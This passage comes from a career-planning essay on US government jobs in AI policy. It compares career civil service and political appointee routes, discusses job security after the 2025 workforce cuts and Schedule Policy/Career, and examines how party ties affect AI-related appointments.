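That is simple extrapolation, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The tasks are mostly in software, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tests. But if it is even roughly right, many of the decisions about testing, security and control will be made in the current presidential term or early in the next. The graduate who starts at GS-9 in mid-2027 would be at GS-11 or perhaps GS-12 when the next president takes office.

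*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives much later dates. The median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, and the median forecaster with a strong record expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100. The definition was demanding, requiring a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. On these dates, the same graduate could spend more than a decade in senior posts under several presidents before it arrives.

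The institute itself said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In late July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, were in between. They expected the first general AI system in October 2032, about three months before the end of the presidential term that begins in 2029.

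Important decisions could be made in the next few years even if the slow forecasts are right, so someone who expects general AI around 2050 still has reason to care who is in office in 2029. Congress may settle the testing centre's powers and budget long before AI outperforms most professionals, and export controls affect who has the chips to train later models.

### A worked comparison

A simple sum shows how much depends on timing. All the numbers in it are the author's assumptions, chosen for illustration. A route's total influence is the sum, over the years that matter, of the chance of holding a post multiplied by the influence of that post in a year:

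total influence = Σ (chance of holding a post × influence of the post)

Suppose a junior career post is worth 0.5 a year and a senior one 1.5. A career civil servant holds a junior post from 2027 through 2032 and a senior one from 2033. An appointee's post is worth 3 a year, but the first chance to get one is in 2029. The candidate's party has a 0.5 chance of governing in any year, and when it governs, the candidate has a chance *q* of holding a post. From 2029, the appointee route therefore has an expected value of 3 × 0.5 × *q*, or 1.5*q*, a year.

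If only 2027 to 2032 matter, the career route scores 6 × 0.5 = 3 and the appointee route scores 4 × 1.5*q* = 6*q*, so the appointee route scores higher if *q* is above 0.5. Over the twenty years from 2027 to 2046, the career route adds 14 senior years worth a total of 21 and reaches 24. The appointee route reaches 27*q*, so it scores higher only if *q* is above about 0.89.

The senior career years may be worth less than this, because OPM has let agencies move posts into Schedule Policy/Career, which has weaker job protection, since March 2026. If the weaker protection cuts the value of a senior career year to 1.0, the threshold for the twenty years falls to about 0.63. The table adds two cases in which the civil servant moves up faster or more slowly.

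| Case | Career route | Appointee route | Appointment wins if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2032 only | 3 | 6*q* | 0.50 |
| 2027–2032, senior career post from 2029 | 7 | 6*q* | never |
| 2027–2046 | 24 | 27*q* | 0.89 |
| 2027–2046, senior career post only from 2037 | 20 | 27*q* | 0.74 |
| 2027–2046, senior career years worth 1.0 | 17 | 27*q* | 0.63 |

A *q* of 0.89 is close to impossible, because it means holding a post in nearly every year that the right party governs over two decades. Even someone who was certain to get a job in January 2029 and left after two and a half years of a four-year term would have a *q* of only about 0.6 for that term. For an applicant with no connections, *q* may be a few per cent, and the career route then comes out ahead in every row.

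The case of a senior post from 2029 is most useful to mid-career people. Anyone who can enter the civil service at a high enough level to be senior within two years does better there even in the short period, however good their political connections. The master's graduate can't enter at that level. The exception in the other direction is someone the present administration would hire now. Two full years as an appointee in 2027 and 2028 would score 6, twice the junior civil servant's score by the end of 2032.

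The appointee route is also risky, because its 6*q* for 2029 to 2032 is an average of two outcomes. If one party governs for the whole term, the route delivers 12*q* when the appointee's party wins and nothing when it loses.

The sum's biggest omission is the work would-be appointees do while waiting for office. Many spend those years at a think tank or a company and can influence policy from there. If each such year is worth 0.5, the same as a junior career post, the appointee route scores 3 + 5*q* for 2027 to 2032 and beats the junior civil servant at any *q* above zero. Over the twenty years, the threshold falls from 0.89 to about 0.62. For a young person, the choice may depend more on the quality of the outside job than on the chance of an appointment.

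The comparison above also leaves out harm. 80,000 Hours thinks government work carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other ways of working on AI policy, partly because bad policies are hard to reverse. On the numbers above, an appointee has six times the influence of a junior official, and one who used it to push a mistaken idea would have a negative score.

Some years also matter more than others. If 2027 and 2028 each mattered three times as much as each of the four years after them, the threshold for the short period would rise from 0.5 to 0.83, because the appointee would miss the most important years. If a senior civil servant's best chance to shape the rules comes in a crisis in 2040, the short-period scores are of little use.

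## How secure each job is since 2025

The worked comparison assumed that a career civil servant who wants to stay for twenty years can do so. That was reasonable before 2025, because an agency that wanted to dismiss a career employee had to follow a long procedure and defend the result before an outside board. In 2025 the government shrank its workforce mostly in ways that avoided this procedure. In June 2026 Trump ended this protection, which political appointees never had, for about 8,000 career officials in posts that influence policy.

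### How removal worked before 2025

An agency could always dismiss a career employee for misconduct or poor work. Once the employee had finished probation, though, the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 normally required these steps:

1. The agency gave at least 30 days' written notice, with specific reasons.
2. The employee had at least seven days to reply in person and in writing, could see the evidence, and could bring a lawyer.
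3. A senior official considered the reply and issued a written decision.
4. The employee could appeal within 30 days to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that works much like a court. The agency had to prove that its charges were more likely true than not, and that dismissal was a reasonable penalty.
5. The losing side could ask the board's members to review the judge's decision, and the employee could then go to a federal appeals court.

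An agency could use a second procedure for poor performance, in which it first gave the employee a chance to improve. If the employee didn't improve, the agency needed less evidence to win an appeal than under the first procedure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated in 2015 that dismissing a permanent employee for poor performance took six months to a year, sometimes longer. Most career employees still have these rights.

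Probationary employees had far fewer protections. Probation usually lasted one year in the competitive service and two years in many other career posts. To dismiss someone during that time, an agency only had to explain in writing why their work or conduct fell short. The employee could appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board on a few narrow grounds, such as dismissal for partisan reasons.

Political appointees in Schedule C and Schedule G don't have the rights to notice and appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), a legal briefing for members of Congress. An agency can dismiss a Schedule C appointee at any time without giving a reason.

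### How people lost their jobs in 2025

The first large round of firings began in February 2025, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) pressed agencies to dismiss probationary staff. Many received form letters citing poor performance. Agencies told a federal court in March that they had dismissed nearly 25,000 people. Judges in California and Maryland ordered agencies to take many of them back, but in April the Supreme Court suspended the California order and an appeals court suspended the Maryland one. The Commerce Department then dismissed the probationary staff it had reinstated. In September the California judge ruled that OPM's instruction had been unlawful, but he thought it was too late to order people back to work.

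Probation also became harder to pass. Under an order Trump signed in April 2025, a probationary employee's job ends automatically unless the agency certifies that keeping them is in the public interest. Before the order, employees became permanent if their managers took no action.

The government's newly recruited AI specialists were at high risk of dismissal. Biden's 2023 AI order had started a hiring drive, and by July 2024 the White House counted more than 200 recruits. Anyone who had joined the competitive service after mid-February 2024 was still on probation when the dismissals began in February 2025. Nearly all the recruits in posts with a two-year trial period were still in it, and others had fixed-term appointments. The US Digital Service, a White House unit of engineers that Trump had turned into the Department of Government Efficiency, lost about 40 people to dismissals that month,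 and another 21 resigned together on February 25.

In February 2025, journalists reported that NIST was expected to dismiss about 500 probationary staff. It dismissed only dozens in the following weeks, and its AI testing centre continued its work.

Far more people left through the deferred resignation programme. On January 28, 2025, OPM emailed almost all civilian federal employees an offer to resign, stop working, and stay on the payroll until the end of September. About 75,000 accepted in the first round, and the total reached about 154,000 after agencies repeated the offer. The programme was formally voluntary, but OPM warned in the email that the government couldn't promise anyone that their job or agency would survive. Removal rights didn't help those who accepted, because employees who resign normally give up the right to appeal.

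The third mechanism was layoffs, which the government calls reductions in force. An agency abolishes posts and ranks the people in them by type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance, so newcomers usually lose their jobs first. The agency normally gives 60 days' notice, and employees can appeal only on the grounds that it broke the rules. Seniority doesn't help when an agency closes a whole office, as the General Services Administration did in March 2025 with 18F, its in-house software team of about 90 people. The State Department laid off about 1,350 employees in July, days after the Supreme Court let the administration's layoff plans proceed. Agencies sent out over 4,000 more notices during the October shutdown, but Congress reversed those in November in the law that reopened the government.

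Science agencies lost a particularly large number of employees. The Partnership for Public Service estimates that nearly 118,000 left between September 2024 and February 2026 (McKenzie, 2026, *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*).

Even employees with full rights found them harder to use. Trump dismissed a Democratic member of the Merit Systems Protection Board in February 2025, and the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while she challenged it. The board then went about half the year with too few members to decide cases. Its judges kept hearing appeals, but the members couldn't review the judges' decisions.

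In June 2025 OPM also proposed a new way to remove permanent staff. Suitability checks, which test whether a person's character and conduct fit them for government work, had mainly applied to applicants and recent hires. The proposed regulation would extend them to conduct after hiring and let OPM direct an agency to dismiss someone. The listed grounds included unpaid taxes, misuse of government resources, and refusing to certify compliance with nondisclosure obligations. The last ground could be important because the administration laid out plans in spring 2026 to have all federal workers sign a nondisclosure agreement, as McKenzie reported.

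### What Schedule Policy/Career changed

The 2025 measures mostly hit people who were new, who agreed to leave, or whose posts the government abolished. Schedule Policy/Career is instead aimed at experienced officials. Trump created it in October 2020 as Schedule F, Biden revoked it in 2021 before it took effect, and Trump revived it under the new name on his first day back in office.

OPM published the regulation for this category, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), on February 6, and it took effect on March 9. The category covers career posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character", which OPM shortens to "policy-influencing". The regulation makes these posts at-will. It also repealed a 2024 Biden administration rule that had let employees appeal if the government moved them into such a category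 against their wishes.

The regulation did not move anyone into Schedule Policy/Career by itself, because only the president can place positions there. Trump did so on June 3 with Executive Order 14410, published in the Federal Register as *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026). In *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, the legal scholar Nick Bednar (2026) counted more than 4,800 positions at 54 agencies in the order's 229-page appendix. Several employees can share one position description, so about 8,000 people hold these positions, around 0.4% of the federal workforce.

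OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told reporters that 97% of the positions were at GS-15 or above. Most of the exceptions are GS-13 and GS-14 staff at OMB. Defense One's *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (2026) notes that the appendix identifies posts by internal codes and doesn't give their grades, so outsiders can't easily check these figures.

Kupor (2026), in *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, told agencies on June 8 that employees in the listed posts had been in Schedule Policy/Career since June 3. Agencies had seven days from the signing of the order to notify them. The guidance that came with his memo included a sample termination notice.

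The new category is close to Schedule C on dismissal and close to an ordinary career post on most other things:

| | Career post after probation | Schedule Policy/Career | Schedule C appointee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | On merit | On merit | Chosen by the administration |
| Notice and chance to reply before dismissal | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board | Yes | No | No |
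| Whistleblower complaints | Office of Special Counsel | Agency's general counsel | No Special Counsel protection |
| Severance pay | Usually, after a layoff | Yes, unless the agency cites poor work or misconduct | No |
| Normally leaves with the president | No | No | Yes |

Employees whose posts moved into this category kept their competitive status, so they can still transfer to an ordinary career job without competing against the public. Agencies can keep paying the student loan benefits and retention bonuses they had already agreed to. They must also set aside a separate bonus pool for the category, and OPM is to create a presidential award for it. New hires have no trial period, but this adds little security because they can be dismissed as easily after ten years as on their first day.

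An employee loses severance pay if the agency cites unacceptable performance or misconduct as the reason in a written dismissal notice, and the employee can't ask the board to decide whether that reason is true. OPM has given agencies a template for an internal grievance process, but the agency runs that process itself.

For AI safety, the change to whistleblower complaints may matter as much as the loss of appeals. The Office of Special Counsel investigates retaliation and other forbidden personnel practices from outside the employee's department. Under the new rules, Defense One reported, complaints from these employees go instead to their own agency's general counsel, who in the large departments is usually a political appointee. If an official believed that her superiors had buried a worrying test of an AI model, she would have to take a complaint about retaliation to a lawyer who works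 for the same leadership, and that leadership could dismiss her without notice. The Office of Special Counsel's independence was already in doubt, though, because Trump had dismissed its head in February 2025.

### Which AI posts are on the list

Each entry in the appendix pairs a job title with a position description number, and only posts with that number move, so not everyone with a listed title is affected. The Justice Department alone has more than 10,000 attorneys, as Bednar noted, which is more people than the order moved across the whole government.

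The AI office most affected is BIS, the export control bureau. The list includes one BIS position description for export policy analysts, five for senior analysts and six for supervisory analysts, along with senior advisers and a director of technology. People in these jobs would work out the technical thresholds in a chip rule, or advise an appointee on whether to loosen one. The list also includes a lead export control analyst and a supervisory one at the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration, which reviews sensitive exports for the armed forces.

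NIST has only four entries, two for senior policy advisers and two for supervisory ones. None mentions the AI testing centre, so the appendix alone doesn't show whether any of the four work there. It lists no NIST scientists or engineers, so someone who builds tests for dangerous model behaviour at NIST is probably still covered by the full removal procedure, while an adviser who briefs the NIST director on those tests may not be.

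In the White House, the order applies almost entirely to OMB. Bednar counted 137 listed positions there in a workforce of 518, which suggests that at least a quarter of the staff have moved. They include policy analysts, economists and programme examiners, the budget officials who review agencies' spending. The list has no heading for the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the National Security Council or the Office of the National Cyber Director. This gives their staff limited protection, because many are appointees or on detail from elsewhere. The legal protection of a career official on detail depends mainly on the home post, so an export analyst lent to the White House could be at-will even if the office they are lent to isn't on the list.

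The State Department told staff that Trump had moved 100 of its positions. Those closest to AI are supervisors of foreign affairs officers, with one position description in the Bureau of Emerging Threats, four in the cyberspace and digital policy bureau, and six in the arms control bureau. A career official who might lead talks on an international AI agreement could hold one of these positions.

At the Pentagon, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has one entry, for a special projects lead. The research and engineering office has more, including general engineers and a computer scientist, so technical jobs aren't always safe. The Energy Department's entries are mostly for programme managers and lawyers, and only two are in its Office of Science. Nearly all researchers at the national laboratories work for the contractors that run the labs, so neither the new category nor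 the old civil service protections apply to them.

The list also includes a few posts with AI in the title, such as the chief data and artificial intelligence officers at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Pentagon's school system. Those jobs are about how the agency itself uses AI and have little to do with severe risks.

### The arguments for and against it

OPM's main argument is that democracy requires the president to be able to replace career officials who resist his programme or do their jobs badly. Voters elect him to carry out that programme, but he has to delegate much of the work to officials they can't remove. In support, the order cites survey results showing that barely two fifths of federal supervisors thought they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter thought they could remove one for seriously poor performance.

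OPM also argues from history that hiring is the essential part of the merit system, and that Schedule Policy/Career keeps it. The Pendleton Act of 1883, which introduced merit hiring, left most employees without any right to appeal a dismissal. Its drafters thought patronage would become pointless once officials could no longer give the vacancy to a political supporter. Veterans gained the right to appeal outside their agency in the 1940s, and most other employees gained it much later. In 1963 a federal appeals court allowed an agency to remove an official from a policy-making post because his superiors thought him unsuited to advancing their policies. OPM's *Schedule Policy/Career* describes the posts as career jobs, not political appointments, and OPM has maintained that the regulation bars loyalty tests, patronage, political discrimination and use of the category for mass layoffs.

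The history is accurate, but it doesn't fully support the new category. According to OPM, Congress decided in 1912 that employees should receive written reasons for a proposed dismissal and a chance to respond. Officials in Schedule Policy/Career no longer have either protection. The survey figures measure what supervisors believe they can do, and a supervisor who has never tried to remove anyone may overestimate the difficulty.

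Critics mainly fear that officials will slant their advice to keep their jobs. Everett Kelley, president of the American Federation of Government Employees, predicted that people who once felt able to report waste and abuse would become afraid to do so. His union also objected to combining easy dismissal with special bonuses, because the combination would reward officials who carry out the administration's aims and threaten those who seem insubordinate. The January 2025 order gave some reason for this fear by making failure to "faithfully implement administration policies" a ground for dismissal.

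OPM's ban on loyalty tests protects employees less than it seems to, because each agency enforces the ban on itself. The law against political discrimination and other abuses in personnel decisions excludes policy-influencing posts, so employees in those posts depend on rules written by their own agency. Honest leaders may apply those rules well, but nobody outside the agency has to check, and an agency that wants to dismiss someone for political reasons doesn't have to state a reason.

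Another complaint is that many of the posts have little to do with policy. Bednar found large numbers of managers in human resources, procurement and budgeting among them, as well as epidemiologists and other scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A Defense Department employee told reporters that all their supervisors were on the list and that none had authority to set policy. This objection is weaker for the AI posts, because a senior export policy analyst does influence policy, which is why someone worried about AI would want the job.

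### The lawsuits and the room for expansion

Several groups sued before Trump's June order, including the National Treasury Employees Union, the American Federation of Government Employees and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility. Courts put most of the litigation on hold until Trump had moved some posts, so the order allowed it to resume. The Treasury union's case is in Washington, and the environmental group is suing in Maryland with four unions.

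One dispute is over what the law lets the president do. Congress allowed him to except posts from the competitive service when "necessary" for good administration. The Congressional Research Service points to *NTEU v. Horner*, in which an appeals court struck down a similar reclassification because OPM hadn't justified it. OPM answers that this time it has explained its reasons at length. It also had the president move the posts himself, and courts have held that the president isn't an "agency" under the law that lets people challenge arbitrary agency decisions.

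A second argument rests on the Constitution. The Supreme Court has held that employees who can be fired only for cause have a property interest in their jobs, which the government can't take without due process. Bednar thinks this is a serious claim for people who already had protection when their posts moved to Schedule Policy/Career. It would be much weaker for someone who knowingly accepts a post in that schedule. He also argues that OPM ignored or misrepresented many of the objections to its proposal, which drew about 40,500 comments, 94% of them opposed. He hoped the lower courts would be persuaded but expected more hostility at the Supreme Court.

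Individual employees may have to wait to sue. A lawyer who represents federal workers told Defense One that a person must suffer some harm first. She said someone whose post has moved might keep the job and retire without ever facing a disciplinary action, and would then have nothing to sue over.

The list could grow considerably. OPM originally expected about 50,000 posts to move, or roughly 2.5% of the workforce, and the June order lets agency heads ask for more. Bednar suspects that the administration started with mostly senior and supervisory posts because they are the easiest to defend in court, and that a win would make it easier to add others. OPM's earlier instructions covered people involved in "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" unpublished regulations and policy proposals, which would include a GS-12 analyst who helps draft guidance on testing AI models.

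The next president could revoke the orders that allow this reclassification, as Biden revoked an earlier one in 2021, though undoing the February regulation would take longer. The Saving the Civil Service Act, a bill in Congress, would limit any president's power to reclassify career posts in this way. A person who starts a career now may lose and regain job protection several times without changing jobs.

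### Who leaves when the president changes

Career employees may leave even when the law protects their jobs. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis found that senior career employees were more likely to leave after presidential elections, particularly at the start of a new president's term and in agencies whose outlook differed from his. They used personnel records from 1988 to 2011, and also found suggestive evidence that executives a level down stayed longer, apparently hoping to fill the vacancies.

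Those senior officials had full protection, so most of them presumably chose to leave. This is compatible with the earlier finding that the party balance of career staff as a whole didn't change with the president's party, because the effect was in the senior ranks, where officials who lose influence under new leaders have the most reason to retire or take a job outside government. Someone planning a long career could therefore have a secure post and still decide it isn't worth keeping.

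Job security differed greatly between the two routes in those years. Almost every appointee leaves when the other party wins the presidency, whereas most senior career officials then stayed. The gap has since narrowed. On the Partnership's figures, the number of career executives fell by 28% between the end of the Biden administration and January 2026, while the Commerce Department lost about 32% of its Schedule C and non-career SES appointees in 18 months. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a net change across the government and the second counts departures from one department. But senior career officials seem to have been leaving about as fast as appointees and, unlike appointees, they weren't due to leave in January 2029 anyway.

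Even in 2025, an exceptionally bad year, the average career employee was noticeably more likely to stay than an appointee in the middle of a term. Kupor put departures that year at about 317,000, or around 14% of all employees, including ordinary retirements and people who took the resignation offer. The Commerce appointees left at a rate equal to about 23% a year.

### Which career posts are still safer

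The safest posts for someone working on AI are technical or analytical jobs between about GS-11 and GS-14, once probation is over. An AI tester at NIST or a licensing officer at BIS normally still has the right to notice, a reply and an appeal if the agency tries to fire them. The main dangers are pressure to resign and a layoff that abolishes the whole office. An office established by law is safer from such a layoff than one that exists only because a cabinet secretary wants it, which is one reason the bill to establish the testing centre by statute matters to its staff.

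New recruits are much less secure, and the government dismissed them in bulk in 2025. A person who joins in mid-2027 would finish a one-year probation in mid-2028, about six months before the next president takes office. Someone with a two-year trial period would still be in it when the new administration arrived.

At GS-15, job security depends on the post. A senior export policy analyst on the list is about as easy to dismiss as a Schedule C appointee, but doesn't have to leave when the president does. The job still offers continuity if new leaders choose to keep such officials. Nobody can yet quantify how likely that is, because no president of the other party has taken office with the category in force.

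The master's graduate in the earlier example needs at least five years to reach GS-15, and promotion to that grade may end the protection. A candidate for a senior post can ask for its position description number before accepting and look it up in the appendix. Refusing a job only because it is at-will would often be a mistake, since many of the posts with the most influence over AI policy are at-will. But anyone who takes one should plan their savings and next job much as a political appointee would.

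## How party ties open and close jobs

Anyone in an at-will post, political or career, keeps it only while the leadership trusts them, and in Washington much of that trust depends on party. Party affiliation largely determines who is considered for a political appointment. The law forbids agencies to consider it in ordinary career hiring, but since 2025 politics has come closer to that process too.

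### How a person gets a label

Most people become identified with a party through their work. In its review of electoral careers, 80,000 Hours warns that political work affects a person's public profile for life. Someone who works for a Republican will find it harder to work for a Democrat later, and vice versa, and some think tanks also care about party ties. A job in Congress has nearly the same effect, because staff there almost always pick a party and, as 80,000 Hours notes elsewhere, rarely switch.

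People remain associated with political jobs long after they leave them. After President Trump broke with the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, Fox News looked into the political backgrounds of Anthropic's policy staff and reported that its head of government affairs for North America had worked for Jay Inslee, a Democrat, in Congress. Inslee left Congress in 2012.

Donations are easier to look up than most people realise. The Federal Election Commission publishes the name, employer and occupation of anyone who gives a federal candidate more than $200 in an election cycle. Smaller gifts can appear too, because ActBlue and WinRed, the main online platforms for Democratic and Republican donors, report every gift they pass on. About 30 states also record voters' party on the electoral roll. Anyone with personnel records and voter registrations can easily connect an official to a party by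 matching the two, as the economists described earlier did.

An employer's political label can change within weeks. Ma (2026) reported in Fortune that Trump called Anthropic "woke" and "leftwing" when he cut it off from government work for refusing to give the armed forces unrestricted use of its models. People who had joined the company years earlier to do technical research then had a politically awkward employer on their résumés.

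Being associated with a movement has a similar effect, and denying the association may not help. Effective altruism, which urges people to use evidence to do the most good with their time and money, has funded much of the work on AI safety. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that neither of the siblings who run Anthropic has identified as an effective altruist. Trump's allies still set out to make one of them, Dario Amodei, the face of AI "doomerism", according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

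The table puts the sources of a label in rough order, starting with the ones that bind a person most.

| Source of the label | How visible | How reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign work | High: colleagues, press, résumé | Very low |
| Job with a member of Congress | High: public payroll records | Low, somewhat better for technical committee staff |
| Public posts | High: anyone can search them | Low: copies survive deletion, though later writing can outweigh them |
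| Donations | High for anyone who checks | Low, though gifts to the other side change how they look |
| Employer or funder | High: on the résumé | Medium: depends on current politics |
| Party registration | Medium: varies by state | High: one form changes it, though old files survive |

A $50 donation from ten years ago matters much less than a year working on a presidential campaign, and a candidate with a good sponsor can usually explain the donation.

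### Vetting for an appointment

The process goes roughly as follows, according to *U.S. Executive branch appointments*:

1. The candidate gathers the information that the later forms require, including past jobs and finances.
2. The candidate sends a résumé to the Office of Presidential Personnel or, between an election and the inauguration, to the transition team.
3. The personnel office, transition team or agency interviews the candidate, who also fills in a personal questionnaire.
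4. After a preliminary offer, the candidate completes forms for a background investigation (the SF-86 for national security posts, the SF-85 for low-risk ones) and a financial disclosure (the public OGE 278e or the confidential OGE 450).
5. Investigators and vetters ask follow-up questions, and the agency's ethics officials settle any conflicts of interest.
6. Candidates for the most senior posts have a Senate hearing and vote. The others receive the appointment and take the oath.

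Politics matters mostly at the second and third steps. The personnel office checks whether the candidate will support the president's programme and whether anything in their past could embarrass him. Staff look at donations, old posts and former employers, and may test the candidate's instincts, as when they asked people to predict Trump's views on AI liability. A worrying answer on the questionnaire doesn't necessarily end the process, but the candidate will have to explain it.

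For the background investigation, candidates fill out the SF-86, which covers foreign contacts, drug use, debts and criminal records, but not how they voted. Lying on the form is a crime, so a candidate who conceals something is in much more trouble than one who admits it.

People from AI companies face an extra difficulty at the fifth step. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, so a researcher with shares in an AI company would probably have to sell them. Ethics rules also normally bar new officials for a year from working on specific matters involving a former employer. So a former Anthropic researcher might need special permission to test Anthropic's models during that year, whichever party is in power.

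### AI appointments that ties helped or blocked

The clearest recent case is Collin Burns, who lost the directorship of the AI testing centre after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a story in the conservative Daily Signal, reported that the Commerce Department had chosen Chris Fall while Burns was still going through onboarding. A department official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

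The accounts differ over the motive and over whether Burns had really started, but in both a former Anthropic employee was replaced by someone who had served in Trump's first term. The government objected less consistently to Anthropic's technology than to Burns. Mitchell also cited an Axios report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, although the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk.

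Under Biden, ties to effective altruism drew complaints but didn't prevent appointments. In March 2024 the technology site VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff had threatened to resign over the expected hiring of Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making AI systems behave as intended. The staff feared that his ties to the movement would compromise the AI Safety Institute's objectivity. The Commerce Department made him the institute's head of AI safety in April.

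Jason Matheny, the founding director of a Georgetown University centre on security and technology, held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that he used a little-known law to bring in staff who later pushed for policies Anthropic supported. Matheny and those staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, which some called a conflict of interest. In his defence, few institutions had trained AI policy specialists by 2021, and many of those shared the same funders, so almost any expert team would have had such ties. But the ties still gave political opponents material for criticism several years later.

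Money can also help someone get an appointment. David Sacks hosted a fundraiser for Trump in June 2024 and became his AI czar, even though he had said after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol that Trump had disqualified himself from national office. Jacob Helberg, a technology adviser and former Democratic donor, gave $1 million to support Trump in 2024 and became the State Department's senior economic official, with AI supply chains among his responsibilities. Both men had other qualifications, and neither case proves that money bought the job. But the cases suggest that rich and well-connected people can change political allegiance more easily than a former campaign organiser can.

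Belonging to the president's party doesn't guarantee job security either. David Feith, who had served in the State Department in Trump's first term, ran technology policy at the National Security Council until April 2025. He and several colleagues lost their jobs just after the activist Laura Loomer met Trump and accused officials of disloyalty. Trump denied that she had influenced the dismissals.

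Appointees' jobs also depend on the person who brought them in. In June 2026 Bill Pulte, then acting director of national intelligence, fired six appointees of his predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard (Lillis, Cohen and Holmes, 2026, *Trump’s acting chief of national intelligence fires 6 political appointees*). He also sent back 45 career officials who were on detail (on loan) from other agencies. These officials kept their jobs, which is one of the main advantages of a detail.

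Hostility to effective altruism became official in September 2026, when the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", Scribner reported. Emil Michael, the under secretary who attributed the push for AI safety to a "deep-rooted ideology", now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. In a memo, the White House accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Neither article describes a formal ban on hiring effective altruists, but a candidate for an appointment in this administration should expect questions about a grant from one of the movement's funders or a talk at one of its conferences.

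### What serving one president does to later chances

A political appointment rules out most political posts under the other party and may also rule out jobs at some partisan or partisan-leaning nonprofits, according to *U.S. Executive branch appointments*. The experience is an advantage within the appointee's own party. 80,000 Hours notes that White House alumni often move into senior agency jobs or return later in more senior political roles.

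Michael Kratsios was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, worked at Scale AI while Biden was president, and returned to government in 2025 as director of OSTP.

Some people do work for administrations of both parties. Lynne Parker worked on AI at OSTP in Trump's first term, stayed under Biden until 2022 as head of the office that coordinated the national AI programme, and came back under Trump in 2025. She was a computer science professor and worked mostly on research policy, where the parties disagreed less. A technical specialist may be able to do the same, but someone who drafts a president's most contested order probably can't.

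### Life out of power

Most appointees have to find other work when the presidency changes hands. Think tanks hire many of them, including openly partisan ones such as the Center for American Progress for Democrats and the America First Policy Institute for Trump's supporters. 80,000 Hours also recommends government contractors and federally funded research centres, where many people work while their party is out of power. RAND, the best known, made Matheny its president in 2022.

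Congress is another option, since both parties need staff there no matter who is president. The majority party has more influence over legislation, but a job with the minority can still lead to a better one after the next election.

AI companies also hire former officials. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Such a move keeps a person close to the technology, but if the company falls out with the next president, the person can be associated with the company as well as with the administration they served.

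Ethics law limits what former officials can do for a new employer, and the main limits apply to career staff as well as appointees:

- They may never try to influence the government on someone else's behalf about a specific contract, investigation or similar matter that they worked on personally and substantially.
- For two years, they may not do so about specific matters that were pending under their official responsibility in their last year.
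- Senior officials may not lobby their former agency for anyone else for one year, even on matters they had nothing to do with. The pay threshold, just under $200,000 in basic salary, leaves out General Schedule staff.
- The most senior officials, such as cabinet secretaries, have a two-year ban that also covers top officials elsewhere in government.

These rules mostly restrict contact with the government. A former BIS official could normally join a think tank and write about chip controls the next day, and could advise a chip company behind the scenes on general policy. But if she had worked on that company's export licence, she could never argue the company's side of that case to her old colleagues. Writing a broad regulation doesn't usually trigger this lifetime ban, because a broad regulation isn't a matter between specific parties.

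Presidents sometimes add stricter limits through an ethics pledge. Biden issued an order requiring his appointees to sign one, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A future appointee should read any pledge that applies before accepting a post, because a long lobbying ban could rule out an obvious next job.

### How far party reaches into career jobs

The Hatch Act of 1939 restricts federal employees' political activity. In their own time, most career staff, including testers at NIST and licensing officers at BIS, may volunteer for a campaign, give money and put up a yard sign. They may not run for partisan office, ask for political donations, use their position to influence an election, or do anything political on duty or in a government building.

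Career members of the Senior Executive Service, and staff of the National Security Council and the main intelligence agencies, face stricter rules. They may not take an active part in a partisan campaign even at weekends, although they can still vote, donate and attend rallies. Penalties for breaking the Hatch Act range from a reprimand to dismissal and a ban on federal employment of up to five years. A career official's donations appear in public records like anyone else's.

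A separate body of law protects employees from political pressure. Agencies may not discriminate by party when they fill ordinary career posts or when they promote or dismiss the people in them, and they may not force anyone into political activity. In *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment generally bars officials from requiring party support for hiring or promotion, except in jobs where party affiliation is an appropriate requirement. Most political appointments fit that exception. The main statutory ban does not cover posts in Schedule Policy/Career, so employees in those posts depend on their own agencies' rules for that protection.

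In May 2025, OPM and the White House tested these limits with the Merit Hiring Plan. They told agencies to include four short essay questions in applications for most jobs at GS-5 and above. In one, applicants were asked to explain how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities, and to name one or two that mattered to them.

Supporters can reasonably reply that every career official has to carry out lawful policy, and that an employer may ask how a recruit would do it. But asking applicants which of the president's orders matter to them goes further, because it rewards enthusiasm for those orders. A chemist applying to test AI models might have nothing honest to say about any of them.

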